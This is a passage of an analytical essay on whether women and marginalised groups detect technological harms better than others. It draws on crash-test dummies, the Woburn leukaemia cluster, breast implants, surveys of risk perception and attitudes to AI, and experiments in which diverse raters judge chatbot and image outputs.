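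These figures leave out most cases of whiplash because doctors usually grade it as minor, even though it is the most common disabling injury in car crashes. In *Average female and male dummy responses in rear impact tests*, Svensson (2026) tested seats from two car models that had protected women and men differently in real crashes. The tests were run at 16 km/h with one dummy built like an average man and another built like an average woman. The dummies moved differently enough that results from one could not substitute for results from the other. Most car models protect men better against whiplash.

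A woman who breaks an ankle in a crash can't tell whether a man in her seat would have been unhurt. Analysts found the difference in injury risk between women and men in databases of thousands of crashes, and engineers studying whiplash built a crash-test dummy modelled on the average woman. Injured women later campaigned for change. One of them, Maria Weston Kuhn, founded the group Drive US Forward after she was injured in a crash. She backed a bill on the subject in *Fischer Reintroduces She DRIVES Act to Improve Passenger Vehicle Safety*, from the Office of Senator Deb Fischer.

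US rules still do not require THOR-05F, the new dummy designed around female bodies. NHTSA and the manufacturer Humanetics built prototypes between 2015 and 2018. Crash tests in the rear seat broke parts of the dummy's chest, so engineers redesigned it. Hutter, Moorhouse and colleagues (2026) report in *NHTSA's THOR-05F Development Update* that engineers repeated the main assessments in 2024 and 2025. The government published the design in November 2025. Carmakers can now buy the dummy, but the U.S. Department of Transportation will consider it for official tests only after a final rule. Despite its headline, NBC News' *Federal government to require car companies to use female crash test dummies* gives 2027 or 2028 as the earliest likely date for its use in safety testing.

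The She DRIVES Act would order regulators to adopt it. The bill originally gave them 15 days, but the version on the U.S. Congress website strikes out that deadline. Legisletter's *S. 161*, a page that tracks the bill, lists no action between July 2025, when the bill reached the Senate calendar, and June 2026. The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

The decades of relying on a scaled-down male dummy were probably neglect. The recent delay is harder to judge because the male version of the new dummy, which was years ahead of the female one, was delayed too. NHTSA proposed a rule for the male version in 2023 and had still not settled its next steps in early 2026.

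### The Woburn leukaemia cluster

In the 1960s Woburn, a small industrial city north of Boston, opened two new wells, called G and H. Officials thought the water was safe because it passed the routine tests for bacteria, but nobody tested it for industrial solvents.

Anne Anderson's young son fell ill with leukaemia in 1972. At the hospital and in local shops she kept meeting other families with the same disease, and she began to suspect the water, which tasted and smelled bad. She asked officials to test it, but they declined. In 1979, after someone dumped barrels of waste near the wells, the state tested the wells, found the solvent trichloroethylene and other chemicals, and shut the wells down. Anderson and her minister, Bruce Young, then asked for cases through the local newspaper and plotted them on a map. They found twelve cases, and half of the children lived close together.

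The sociologist Phil Brown studied the Woburn case in *Popular epidemiology and toxic waste contamination* (1992). "Popular epidemiology" is his term for residents gathering evidence about a disease, looking for its cause and recruiting experts to help them. According to Discover's *The Lifesaving Work of the Man Behind "A Civil Action"*, Woburn reminded him of Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State whose residents had assessed their own chemical contamination. Brown was particularly interested in how lay people and professionals disagree about evidence. Scientists normally want strong statistical proof before they name a cause, which risks missing a real one, while parents whose children drink the water would rather act on weaker evidence and risk a false alarm.

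State and federal investigators reported in 1981 that Woburn had twelve cases of childhood leukaemia where they would have expected 5.3. If cases occur independently, the chance of at least twelve is

P(X ≥ 12) = 1 − Σ e^(−5.3) 5.3ᵏ / k!, summed over k from 0 to 11,

which is about 0.8%. That looks convincing until one remembers that Massachusetts has 351 cities and towns. If all of them were the size of Woburn, about three would have a cluster at least this large by luck, and their residents would find it just as alarming. The investigators confirmed the cluster, but couldn't link it to the water.

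Later researchers asked whether the sick children had received more of the contaminated water. Steven Lagakos, Barbara Wessen and Marvin Zelen of Harvard (1986) found that they had, using a telephone survey that hundreds of local volunteers helped carry out. Critics objected that the volunteers had a stake in the answer. The state health department then compared 19 children with leukaemia with 37 similar children without it. In its 2002 results, children whose mothers had drunk the well water while pregnant had about eight times the odds of leukaemia. The margin of error ran from slightly lower odds to 95 times the odds, but the odds rose with the amount of well water reaching the mother's home, and this trend was statistically significant. The water that children drank after birth made no clear difference.

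So the residents were probably right about the water, although too few children fell ill for any study to settle it. They certainly noticed the problem first, and officials were slow to listen, which fits the report's fourth and fifth predictions. But Woburn is better evidence about disputes between ordinary people and experts than about marginalised groups. Most of the families were white, and their advantage over the experts came from living near one another and having sick children.

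### Silicone breast implants

Silicone gel breast implants went on sale in the United States in the 1960s. The law did not require makers of medical devices to prove them safe until 1976, and even then it let existing products stay on the market. Manufacturers assumed that silicone was inert in the body. In the 1980s women with implants began to report joint pain, exhaustion and connective-tissue diseases such as lupus and scleroderma, in which the immune system attacks the body. In 1992 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took most silicone implants off the market because their makers had not shown that they were safe. Hundreds of thousands of women joined a settlement, and the manufacturer Dow Corning went bankrupt.

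Marcia Angell, then an editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, pointed out that the reports could be a coincidence. About a million American women had implants, and about 1% of women have a connective-tissue disease. Even if implants were harmless, one would expect about 10,000 women to have both. Each of them would have good reason to suspect her implants, but she couldn't tell from her own body whether they had caused her disease.

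To find out, researchers had to compare women with and without implants. In 1994 Sherine Gabriel and colleagues at the Mayo Clinic compared 749 women who had implants with about 1,500 who did not, and found nearly identical rates of disease. In 1999 the Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government on health, reviewed all the evidence and rejected the link. It also found that implants often ruptured, hardened the tissue around them or led to further operations. Many women had complained of these problems too, but those complaints had received much less attention.

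In 1997 two doctors described a different disease, a rare cancer of the immune system called anaplastic large-cell lymphoma, in a woman who had it next to her implant. In 2008 a Dutch study found that women with implants had about 18 times the odds of this lymphoma in the breast, though only eleven women in the study had the disease. The FDA first warned of a possible link in 2011. By July 2019 it had counted 573 cases and 33 deaths worldwide, most of them involving Allergan's rough-surfaced implants, and it asked the company to recall those implants. In 2021 it ordered its most serious kind of warning for all breast implants and made sellers give every patient a checklist of the risks. In 2022 it warned of other cancers in the scar tissue around implants.

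The earlier studies had little chance of finding this lymphoma. If it affects one woman in 3,000, a study of 749 women would include 0.25 cases on average. Patients noticed the swelling, but pathologists and surgeons made the connection to implants, because the cancer is so unusual that even a few cases beside implants looked suspicious.

The older question of whether implants cause disease has also partly reopened. Abdulla Watad and colleagues (2018) compared about 24,600 Israeli women who had implants with 98,600 who did not, and found 22% higher odds of an autoimmune or rheumatic disease in women with implants. However, women who choose implants may differ in other ways, and the FDA criticised an American study with similar results for inconsistent data. The 2021 warning mentions the symptoms women report but does not state that implants cause them.

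The women were right that manufacturers had sold implants without adequate tests. They seem to have been wrong that implants cause lupus or scleroderma on anything like the scale they feared, though a small effect remains possible. The lymphoma doesn't vindicate the original warning, because almost nobody had predicted it. Any tally of past warnings depends on how specifically the person counting describes them. A historian could count this one as correct if they summed it up as "implants are dangerous", but as a mistake if they summed it up as "implants cause lupus".

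### What sociologists made of such cases

Wajcman's view that gender and technology shape each other helps explain why appliances did not free up women's time. The home washing machine beat the commercial laundry partly because families did not pay housewives for their labour. Its success then made unpaid laundry look like a natural part of a woman's day. With a different division of labour, other machines might have succeeded. Users can also influence manufacturers. Telephone companies once discouraged women from chatting on a device meant for business, but later made money from those calls. Wajcman's account is more useful for explaining a case afterwards than for predicting one, since almost any outcome can be described as mutual shaping.

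In *Power, Technology and the Phenomenology of Conventions* (1991), the sociologist Susan Leigh Star describes ordering a hamburger at McDonald's without onions, to which she was allergic. It took so long that she learned to accept the standard burger and scrape the onions off. Most customers were served quickly and didn't notice the system's rules, but Star did because she didn't fit them. Other scholars of technology at the time were studying the engineers and managers who built large systems. Star argued that this hid the work done by everyone whom those systems fitted badly, and she wanted research on standards to begin with those people.

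A short woman who moves her seat forward to reach the pedals does the same kind of work as Star did with her onions. NHTSA's researchers studied people who died in frontal crashes despite wearing seat belts, and found that personal factors, such as age, height and seating position, played a part for 32% of the women and 18% of the men. Star's method would be to ask whom the designer's "right" seating position was meant for, rather than to describe these people as sitting wrongly.

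Star's argument assumes less than standpoint theory does. The person who doesn't fit need not understand the system, because a researcher can learn where to look from her difficulty alone. This was true of crash-test dummies, where women's injuries exposed a fault that the women could not have diagnosed themselves. The weakness is that every standard fits somebody badly, and an allergy to onions matters much less than a broken pelvis. Star's method identifies standards that may do harm, but somebody still has to measure how much harm each one does.

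### The false alarms that nobody wrote down

The bias of histories towards warnings that came true can be large. Suppose that 10% of all warnings about a technology are right, and that historians later write about 80% of the correct ones and 2% of the mistaken ones. The share of correct warnings in the history books is then

(0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.02) ≈ 82%.

A reader of these books would conclude that people who raise the alarm are usually right, when they are usually wrong. The books leave out false alarms and misses, the harms that nobody noticed. Calculating d′, which measures how well people distinguish real harms from harmless cases, requires both.

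Some famous alarms have been false. In the late 1990s many parents came to believe that the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella had caused their children's autism. Their experience must have felt very much like Anderson's in Woburn. They too had sick or disabled children, met other parents with the same story and faced officials who told them they were mistaken. In this case the officials were right. Anders Hviid and colleagues (2019) followed more than 650,000 Danish children and found that the vaccinated ones were no more likely to develop autism.

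The remedy is to start from a complete list of warnings, including the forgotten ones. Michael Goodman and colleagues (2012) did this for cancer clusters, collecting 428 investigations by US state and federal authorities since 1990. The investigators had checked 567 suspected excesses of particular cancers and confirmed 72 of them, or 13%. They linked three to a suspected exposure and found a clear cause for only one. These results understate how often residents were right, because a real cause can be hard to prove from a handful of cases in one neighbourhood. Even so, the rate is much lower than reading about Woburn would suggest. The list doesn't sort the alarms by who raised them, so it can't show whether poor communities are better or worse than rich ones at telling a real cluster from chance.

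## Surveys of who sees technology, and AI, as risky

Surveys avoid one weakness of the histories, because researchers ask everyone the same questions, including people whose fears never came true and people who had none. In the winter of 1992–93, interviewers telephoned about 1,500 Americans and asked how much risk each of 25 hazards posed to the health of the American public. The hazards included cigarettes, street drugs, nuclear waste, radon and air travel. Respondents chose one of four answers, from "almost no health risk" to "high health risk".

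*Gender, Race, and Perception of Environmental Health Risks* (Flynn, Slovic and Mertz, 1994) compared how 1,275 white and 214 nonwhite people rated 25 hazards. White women gave every hazard a higher average rating than white men did. Earlier researchers had attributed similar gaps to women's role as mothers or their unfamiliarity with science. Those explanations should apply to women of every race, but nonwhite women and men differed significantly on only one hazard, stress. Nonwhite men's ratings differed significantly from white men's on 20 hazards. Psychologists call this difference between white men and everyone else the white male effect.

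"Nonwhite" here mostly means Black and Hispanic. Only 15 of the 214 were Asian, which matters for the AI surveys below.

### A few white men or most of them?

Researchers often attribute the effect to a small group of men who rate risks unusually low. *Gender, race, and perceived risk* (Finucane, Slovic and colleagues, 2000) puts the group at 30% of white men. To identify the group, Flynn and colleagues ranked white men by their average rating and removed them one by one, starting with the lowest, until the remaining white men had the same average as everybody else. In their manuscript, they removed 246 of 616 white men, or 40%.

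The procedure would find such a group even if none existed. Suppose that ratings follow a bell curve and that the white men's curve has the same shape as everyone else's but sits lower. The share p of white men to remove is then the one that satisfies

gap = φ / (1 − p),

where the gap is in standard deviations and φ is the height of the bell curve at the cut-off. For a gap of half a standard deviation, p is 30%. The correlation that Flynn and colleagues report between being a white man and giving low ratings, 0.33, implies a gap of about 0.7 standard deviations, and p is then about 44%. They needed 40%. So the data fit a general difference between white men and other people about as well as they fit a distinct group of fearless men.

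The 246 men were richer, better educated and more conservative than the other respondents, and 48% of them trusted government and industry to manage technological risks, compared with 31% of the rest. Half of them disagreed that local residents should be able to close a nuclear plant they thought was badly run, compared with a quarter of the rest. But these differences would also appear if trust and low ratings of risk went together across the whole population.

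### Three explanations

Flynn and colleagues suggested that white men may worry less about risk because they run many of the technologies that other people find dangerous, and benefit a good deal from them. This explanation is based on power and trust. Income and education alone don't explain the effect, which hardly shrank when the researchers controlled for them and several other factors. Trust complicates the explanation, because Finucane and colleagues found that white men's trust in institutions had limits and that they preferred to manage risks themselves.

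A related explanation is that people who feel vulnerable or unfairly treated see more danger. Satterfield, Mertz and Slovic (2004), in *Discrimination, Vulnerability, and Justice in the Face of Risk*, tested this on 1,192 Americans, with extra interviews in Black, Hispanic and Asian neighbourhoods. They used six questions to measure vulnerability, such as whether people often felt discriminated against and how good their medical care was. They used four more to measure belief in environmental injustice, such as whether minority communities lack the political clout to keep hazardous facilities away. About half of the nonwhite respondents said they often felt discriminated against, compared with 18% of white men.

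When Satterfield and colleagues controlled for how vulnerable and unfairly treated people felt, the effect of race on risk ratings fell from 0.22 to 0.10, where 0 means no effect. The effect of gender fell only from 0.28 to 0.24. These feelings may therefore account for about half of the racial gap, but they account for little of the gap between women and men. White men who scored high on both measures rated risks much as everyone else did, although there were only 34 of them.

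The influence could also run the other way. One of the six questions asked people whether their whole world felt like it was falling apart, and anyone who agrees will probably find most hazards alarming. A study that Satterfield and colleagues cite gives some support for the explanation. It found that men and women living in neighbourhoods with many hazards did not differ in how risky they thought things were.

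Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2007), in *Culture and Identity-Protective Cognition*, argue instead that people dismiss a claim of danger when it threatens activities that give them social standing. They measured how far people favoured hierarchy over equality, and self-reliance over mutual dependence. An earlier draft, *Gender, Race, and Risk Perception* (2005), gives the results for 1,844 Americans. White men who favoured hierarchy and self-reliance were the least worried about the environment. White men who favoured equality and mutual dependence were about as worried as Black men and women with the same outlook.

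In this survey, the difference between Black and white respondents disappeared once the researchers took worldviews into account. Race could still matter, because if discrimination leads people to favour equality, comparing people with the same worldview removes part of race's effect. Some of the groups were also tiny. Only about 12 of the 153 Black men (8%) favoured both hierarchy and self-reliance.

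| Explanation | Who should worry least | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Power and trust | People who run, profit from and trust the institutions behind a technology | People with little power or trust are just as calm |
| Vulnerability and injustice | People who feel secure and fairly treated, whatever their race or sex | The gaps are just as wide among people who feel equally vulnerable |
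| Identity protection | People whose standing depends on the activity that others call dangerous | The same people are calmest about every hazard, whoever's way of life it involves |

Only the identity explanation predicts that the groups who worry most will differ from one hazard to another. Kahan and colleagues expected women who favour hierarchy to be the most worried about the health risks of abortion, because these women see its easy availability as an insult to motherhood. On this view, how much a group worries about AI depends on whose position AI seems to threaten, so there is no reason to expect white men to be calm about AI merely because they were calm about nuclear waste.

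### Women, men and AI

Women are warier of AI than men in almost every large survey. In February 2026, Pew Research Center asked 5,119 American adults what effect AI would have on society over the next 20 years (*Women are more negative about the future of AI than men*, 2026). Among women, 43% expected a negative effect, compared with 36% of men. The difference in optimism was larger, with 11% of women and 22% of men expecting a positive effect.

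*Explaining women's skepticism toward artificial intelligence* (2026), by Borwein, Magistro and colleagues, is the most direct test of why women see AI as riskier than men do. In November 2023 they asked 3,049 Americans and Canadians how far the risks of generative AI outweighed its benefits, on a scale that ran up to 10. Women averaged 4.87 and men 4.38. Northeastern Global News' *Faced with uncertainty, women are more skeptical of AI than men* (2026) describes women as "about 11% more likely" than men to think that the risks outweigh the benefits, but the 11% appears to be how much higher women's average rating was. The gap is modest, and both groups had mixed feelings, with averages slightly below the middle of the scale.

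The researchers measured two possible causes of the gap between women's and men's perceptions of AI risk, and both helped to explain it. To measure risk aversion, they asked people to choose between a certain $1,000 and a 50% chance of $2,000. The two options are worth the same on average, so anyone who takes the certain money is avoiding risk. Someone with no savings has good reason to take it, so the question measures circumstances as well as temperament. To estimate exposure to AI at work, the researchers used education and type of occupation as rough indicators (Hedrih, 2026, *Women perceive AI as riskier than men do, study finds*).

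Borwein and colleagues also ran an experiment in which each person read about a company adopting generative AI. The researchers varied the probability that this would be good for its workforce overall. When the gains were certain, women and men supported the company equally. As the probability fell, women's support dropped faster than men's.

The women needed better odds than the men to accept the change. Everyone who saw a given version of the story had the same information about the odds, so the women cannot have been responding to a danger the men had overlooked. In signal detection theory, this is a difference in the threshold for objecting, and it is not evidence about d′, the ability to tell a harmful case from a harmless one.

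The gap disappeared when an overall gain was certain, even though a change that is "good for the workforce overall" can still leave women worse off. A company can add jobs while cutting clerical ones, which women hold more often than men. Magistro concludes that women's aversion to uncertainty explains the result. That seems right for this scenario, though a story about deepfakes or medical advice might have produced a different one.

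A British study, *Women Worry, Men Adopt?* (Stephany and Duszynski, 2026), used 9,172 responses to government surveys from 2023 and 2024 to examine how people's worries about AI relate to their use of it. It found that 20.9% of men and 15.5% of women used generative AI for personal purposes at least once a week, a gap of 5.4 percentage points. Among people who thought AI was a risk to mental health, the share of men who did so was 16.8 points higher than the share of women.

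The most striking figure in the paper is a gap of 45.7 points between men and women who both worried about mental health and said they understood AI well. It may rest on few people, because the authors show results for any group of at least 50. With 25 men and 25 women, the margin of error could be nearly 30 points either way. If worry about society puts women off, as the authors argue, the gap should also be wide among people with two worries, but it was only 6 points among those who worried about both mental health and jobs.

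Stephany and Duszynski argue that women's hesitation may be a reasonable response to real harms, and that it should not be judged against men's enthusiasm. They are right about the standard. But to establish that the hesitation is reasonable, they would have to show that the harms are as large as the women think, and a survey of attitudes can't show that. The study also can't establish that worry causes people to use AI less, because the government surveyed different people each year. Using a chatbot every day may instead make people less worried about it.

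For *Large Language Models in the UK*, Enock and Margetts (2026) surveyed 2,002 British adults in December 2025 and found men consistently more positive than women about chatbots. In the whole sample, 77% were enthusiastic about the benefits and 70% were worried about the risks, so at least 47% were both. The sample matched the population by age, gender and region, but 93% had used a chatbot, compared with 58% in a 2026 Ipsos study that they cite. People who join online survey panels are probably more at ease with technology than most people.

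### Groups that break the pattern

Black and Hispanic Americans were more worried than white Americans about the hazards of 1993, but less worried about AI in Pew's survey (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Racial and ethnic differences in how adults use and view AI*).

| Expected effect of AI on society | Negative | Positive | Equally both | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White adults | 43% | 15% | 30% | 12% |
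| Hispanic adults | 36% | 18% | 29% | 18% |
| Black adults | 35% | 15% | 32% | 18% |
| Asian adults | 24% | 30% | 38% | 8% |

Excluding people who weren't sure narrows the gap between white and Black adults from eight points to six, with 49% of white and 43% of Black adults expecting a negative effect. Asian adults were the most positive group by a wide margin, and remained so after Pew accounted for gender, age, income and education. However, Pew interviewed Asian adults only in English, which leaves out many recent immigrants.

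These tables don't show white men separately, but we can estimate what a white male effect would require. For white men to be as calm as Black adults, at 35%, white women would have to be at about 51%. Women as a whole are at 43%, so women of other races would have to be at about 30%, well below the men of those races. This is possible but unlikely, so white men are probably no calmer about AI than Black Americans.

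Other researchers have found the same split between gender and race. Haimson and colleagues (2025) surveyed 742 Americans for *AI Attitudes Among Marginalized Populations in the U.S.* and recruited extra people from several marginalised groups. Nonbinary, transgender and disabled participants were more negative about AI than others, while Black participants were more positive than white ones. Cheng and colleagues (2025), who asked Americans for metaphors to describe AI, also found that nonwhite respondents trusted it more.

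General polls provide little evidence on some of these groups. Only four of Enock and Margetts's 2,002 respondents identified as nonbinary, and Pew's 2026 report has chapters on age, gender and race but none on disability. So the best evidence on disabled people comes from a small, deliberately recruited sample.

None of the three explanations predicted these results. The power and vulnerability explanations both imply that Black Americans should be among the most worried. A defender of the vulnerability explanation could reply that Black Americans may feel vulnerable in general but not to AI in particular. That would make the explanation consistent with the results, but researchers would then have to find out separately, for every technology, who feels vulnerable to it.

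Black Americans may be less concerned about AI because someone who expects a doctor or loan officer to be prejudiced may think a machine would treat them more fairly, whether or not it would. Black adults also get more from chatbots in some ways. Pew found that 15% used one for emotional support or advice, compared with 7% of white adults. They may also have heard less about AI's harms. We can't tell from the surveys which of these reasons is right, but if any of them is, low concern would be a poor guide to how exposed people are to harm. People can be at particular risk from face recognition, for example, without being pessimistic about AI as a whole.

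The high optimism among Asian Americans is less surprising given older research. Kahan and colleagues cite a 2003 study in which Taiwanese-American men, like white men, rated health and technology risks as low. The 1993 survey had only 15 Asian respondents, too few to detect this.

Political differences give the identity explanation some support. *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence*, a set of studies from 2021, found that conservatives rated uses of AI as riskier than liberals did. Conservatives were less worried than liberals about pollution and nuclear power, so a fixed tendency to worry can't explain both findings, but a threat to particular ways of life might. Men in the 2021 studies saw less risk in AI than women did.

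But attitudes to AI have since changed faster than worldviews do. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, report that 65% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans lacked confidence in American companies to develop AI responsibly. Two years earlier, there was no meaningful difference between the parties. Over the same period, the share of Democrats who lacked confidence in the government to regulate AI rose by 20 points to 74%, while the share of Republicans fell from 70% to 61%. A Republican president replaced a Democratic one during that time, and some people's answers about the risks of AI apparently depend on who is in charge.

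### Present harms and machine revolt

People on both sides of the argument between AI safety and AI ethics sometimes assume that marginalised groups worry about discrimination and jobs, while only the privileged worry about humans losing control of AI. Few surveys can test this. Stephany and Duszynski's measure of worry about society, for example, covers mental health, the environment, privacy and jobs, but not losing control of AI, so it can't show whether women worry about that more or less than men do.

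Uğur and Dursun (2025), in *The social anatomy of AI anxiety*, asked about the two kinds of harm separately. They gave 1,151 adults nine sets of questions, including one on fear that AI systems would dominate humans and another on fear of losing one's job to AI. If women worried only about present harms, they should have feared job loss more than men did, but feared AI domination no more than men, or even less.

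Neither gap remained statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons, which was needed because making nine comparisons raises the odds of a false result. Gaps between women and men remained on three other measures, including anxiety about surveillance and misuse, but they were small, at about 0.2 standard deviations. If one picked a man and a woman at random, the one from the more anxious sex would score higher about 56% of the time.

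This study gives no reason to think that women care about jobs and men about machine revolt. But it is a single study by researchers at a Turkish university, who recruited people through mailing lists, social media and public institutions, not random sampling. It compares women with men and doesn't cover race or disability. A sample of this size could easily have missed a gap of around 0.1 standard deviations.

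Uğur and Dursun also found that people who thought society was overlooking AI's social risks tended to be more anxious about AI in general. Experiments would be needed to test whether hearing about catastrophe makes people care less about present harms.

### Why are so many alarmed researchers men?

Many of the best-known researchers who warn that AI could cause a catastrophe are men, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Eliezer Yudkowsky. This is puzzling if men, especially white men, tend to see less risk than other people do.

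Good demographic figures on the AI safety field are scarce. The closest come from surveys of effective altruism, a movement that has supplied much of the field's money and many of its researchers. In a 2022 survey of the movement by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, about two-thirds of respondents were men and about three-quarters were white. These figures are only a rough guide to the field, since most people in the movement do not work on AI and many AI safety researchers do not belong to it.

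The large share of men in AI research explains much of the puzzle. Suppose the field has 800 men and 200 women, and 10% of the men and 15% of the women are alarmed about catastrophe. Then 80 men and 30 women are alarmed, so nearly three-quarters of the alarmed researchers are men, even though women in the field are 50% more likely to be alarmed.

The real percentages are unknown, but surveys of specialists are consistent with this example. In a 2025 Pew survey of AI experts, 63% of the men and 36% of the women expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. Flynn and colleagues cite a similar finding from the 1990s that female physical scientists rated nuclear technologies as riskier than their male colleagues did. Technical knowledge doesn't seem to remove the gap. But Pew asked about AI in general, and women in the field could be more worried about discrimination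 without being more worried about catastrophe. If a survey found that women in AI research were less concerned about catastrophe than men in similar jobs, the number of men in the field could no longer be the whole explanation.

The alarmed men are also unusual among men in their profession. People mostly join the AI safety field because they are already worried, so its members' views don't show what men in general think. The field is small enough that all the men in it could be exceptions to the average.

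Critics of the field often say that prosperous white men worry about human extinction because discrimination doesn't affect them. This might explain why such men pay little attention to discrimination, but it doesn't explain their alarm well, since most men who work in AI are equally protected and are optimistic. Access to AI systems explains the alarm better. Collins's domestic workers learned about their employers by working in their homes, and people who train AI systems are well placed to see those systems behave in ways nobody intended. The prediction that marginalised groups will be better at recognising harms tied to their own situation is compatible with engineers being better at recognising harms tied to theirs.

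### What a survey answer measures

Two respondents who give the same answer may have different dangers in mind. Satterfield and colleagues cite research showing that men tend to take "violent crime" to mean assault, while women tend to take it to mean rape. "The risks of AI" is much vaguer, so one respondent may be thinking of unemployment, another of a fabricated nude photograph and a third of robots in a film.

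The women in the 1993 survey rated all 25 hazards as riskier than the men did, including both cigarettes and computer screens. This seems to reflect a lower threshold for concern more than a better ability to tell which hazards are dangerous.

We know enough about a few of the hazards to check whose ratings were more accurate, and neither white men nor other people were clearly better. Coal kills far more people than nuclear power per unit of electricity, mostly through air pollution. Yet 23% of white men called nuclear plants a high risk, and only 16% said so of coal and oil plants. Everyone else got the order wrong by a wider margin. But the gap between white men and other people was also among the widest for suntanning and alcohol, which both kill many people, and white men probably rated those risks too low.

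Researchers could test accuracy on AI by asking for forecasts instead of feelings. Suppose a survey asked for the probability that a given company would cut its clerical staff within two years of adopting AI. The standard way to mark such a forecast is the Brier score,

(forecast − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and a lower score is better. Someone who said 60% would score 0.16 if the cuts came and 0.36 if they didn't. Someone who said 30% would score 0.49 or 0.09. Averaged over many questions, the scores would reward people who worried about the right companies and penalise those who worried about all of them or none.

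Forecasts from a telephone poll would still not test the achievement thesis, because the people polled may never have discussed AI with anyone. A pollster could test whether working on a problem together makes a difference by asking the same forecasting questions of members of disability-rights groups, trade unions and campaigns against online abuse, and of people from similar backgrounds who belong to none of them.

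## Experiments in which different people judge the same AI outputs

In rating experiments, everyone judges the same chatbot reply or picture, which avoids the vagueness of survey questions about "the risks of AI". The experiments also resemble a routine practice at AI companies, which pay raters to say whether a system's outputs are harmful. The companies use these ratings to test and train the system, and to train the automatic filters that screen its outputs.

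### How a majority vote loses a minority's judgement

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) reports that most tasks of this kind use only three to five raters per conversation. Developers then usually reduce the answers to one label by majority vote, which tends to cancel out careless mistakes but also discards what only a few raters know.

Suppose that 13% of the people in a pool of raters recognise a certain insult and nobody else does. A single rater drawn from the pool has a 13% chance of flagging it. The chance that a majority flags it is about 5% with three raters and about 2% with five. If the developer goes by majority vote, hiring more raters therefore makes the insult less likely to be found, even though it measures majority opinion more accurately.

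In the lynching-tree exchange, 9 of the 25 white raters (36%) and 16 of the 23 Black raters (70%) called the chatbot's reply unsafe. If each rater flags a reply with probability p, independently of the others, a majority of three flags it with probability

3p²(1 − p) + p³,

which is about 0.30 for three white raters and 0.78 for three Black raters. So a company's verdict on this reply could depend on whom it happened to hire that day. With three raters drawn from the whole panel of 104, of whom 61 said "unsafe", the probability is 0.63.

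The samples are small, so the gap of 34 percentage points has a margin of error of about 27 points either way. Homan and colleagues also picked this conversation as an illustration. Even if Black and white raters had exactly the same views, chance alone would produce gaps this large in a handful of the 350 conversations the panel judged. The history of lynching makes a real difference very plausible here, but we can't tell from one conversation how common such differences are.

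### Chatbot conversations in 2023

The exchange comes from DICES, a dataset that Google researchers released in 2023. People had tried to provoke an early Google chatbot into saying something unsafe, and 123 Americans then judged 350 of the conversations. Aroyo and colleagues dropped 19 of them for careless work, which left 104 verdicts on each conversation. Each rater answered 16 questions about a conversation, and a single "yes" made that rater's verdict "unsafe". Chatbots have changed a lot since then, but few datasets have so many verdicts on every conversation.

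Race made less difference across the whole dataset than the lynching-tree exchange suggests. Homan and colleagues analysed these conversations together with 990 others rated by Americans and Indians. They found no clear effect of race alone or gender alone, but they did find effects of the two combined. South Asian women were more likely than white raters to see a problem, while East Asian women's odds of calling a conversation unsafe were about half those of white men. Comparing all women with all men would have hidden both differences.

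In *GRASP*, Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023) tested whether members of a group agree with one another more than with outsiders. They divided agreement within the group by agreement with outsiders, so a score above 1 suggests a shared outlook. White men had the highest score, 1.26, and chose "safe" almost three times as often as "unsafe", compared with about twice as often for the whole panel. This looks like the white male effect that Flynn and colleagues found for environmental hazards, but the result comes from only nine white men. The 16 Black women scored 1.13 and the nine Asian women 0.54, so the Asian women agreed with outsiders more than with each other.

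Google's safety experts had labelled the same 350 conversations, so their labels can serve as a rough reference. The experts judged 30% of the conversations unsafe when most of the crowd had judged them safe, and the reverse was true for only 4%. Homan and colleagues also compared the raters' answers with the experts' ratings of how severe each harm was. Every racial group flagged more conversations as severity rose, but the increase was largest among Indigenous and South Asian raters.

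This result comes closer than any other in these experiments to showing a higher d′ in a marginalised group, because raters whose answers follow severity more closely are better at telling serious harm from trivial harm. But only ten raters were Indigenous, and the answer key was itself a set of opinions.

### Pictures judged by 30 groups

*Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment on AI-generated images, which produced a dataset called DIVE. The researchers recruited 637 raters in the United States and Britain, about 20 for every combination of two genders, three age bands and five ethnicities. Each person judged about 50 of 1,000 pairs, each made up of a request and the picture an AI model had produced from it. Many requests sounded innocent, such as "beautiful secretary" or "a group of typical scientists".

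The raters disagreed a great deal. Their overall agreement was 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what random answers would give. Raters from the same group agreed only slightly more, with scores of 0.25 among women, 0.26 among Black raters and 0.27 among white raters.

Women and Black raters saw more harm on average. A randomly chosen woman's rating is higher than a randomly chosen man's with probability 0.55, counting ties as half. A Black rater's is higher than a white rater's with probability 0.57. Both figures would be 0.50 if there were no difference. If the scores followed bell curves, these gaps would be about 0.18 and 0.25 standard deviations. The difference in height between men and women is much larger, with a randomly chosen man taller than a randomly chosen woman about nine times in ten.

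Each rater gave the image two scores from 0 to 4, one for how harmful they found it and one for how harmful they thought other people would find it.

| Raters | Average harm to self | Average harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 1.08 | 1.33 |
| Men | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Black raters | 1.20 | 1.35 |
| White raters | 0.77 | 1.15 |

Both gaps shrink by more than half when people judge harm to others, and the two probabilities fall to 0.52 and 0.53. A white rater who gives an image 0 for himself and 2 for other people has noticed the problem, but it doesn't hurt him. So a good part of the difference seems to come from how much an image affects the person looking at it, which supports the exposure claim more than the detection claim. The requests also mentioned Black people more often than other ethnic groups, and women and girls nearly twice as often as men and boys, so the raters who reported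 the most harm were often looking at pictures of people like themselves.

Small average differences can still change some verdicts. To find out how many, Rastogi and colleagues simulated the small panels that companies use. For each image, they drew five ratings from one group and five from everyone else, compared the two averages with a threshold for "unsafe", and repeated this 100 times. They counted the images that the group usually flagged and the others usually passed.

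In each of three categories (sexually explicit, violent and biased), women flagged 9 to 14 images that men passed. South Asian, Latino and Black raters each flagged 24 to 28 biased images that everyone else passed, or about 5% to 6% of the 450 images in that category. White raters passed 17 biased images that the other groups flagged.

Some of these differences are probably due to chance. Each image had only about six ratings from each ethnic group, so 100 draws of five ratings mostly pick the same people. Two unusually sensitive people among the six would influence nearly every draw.

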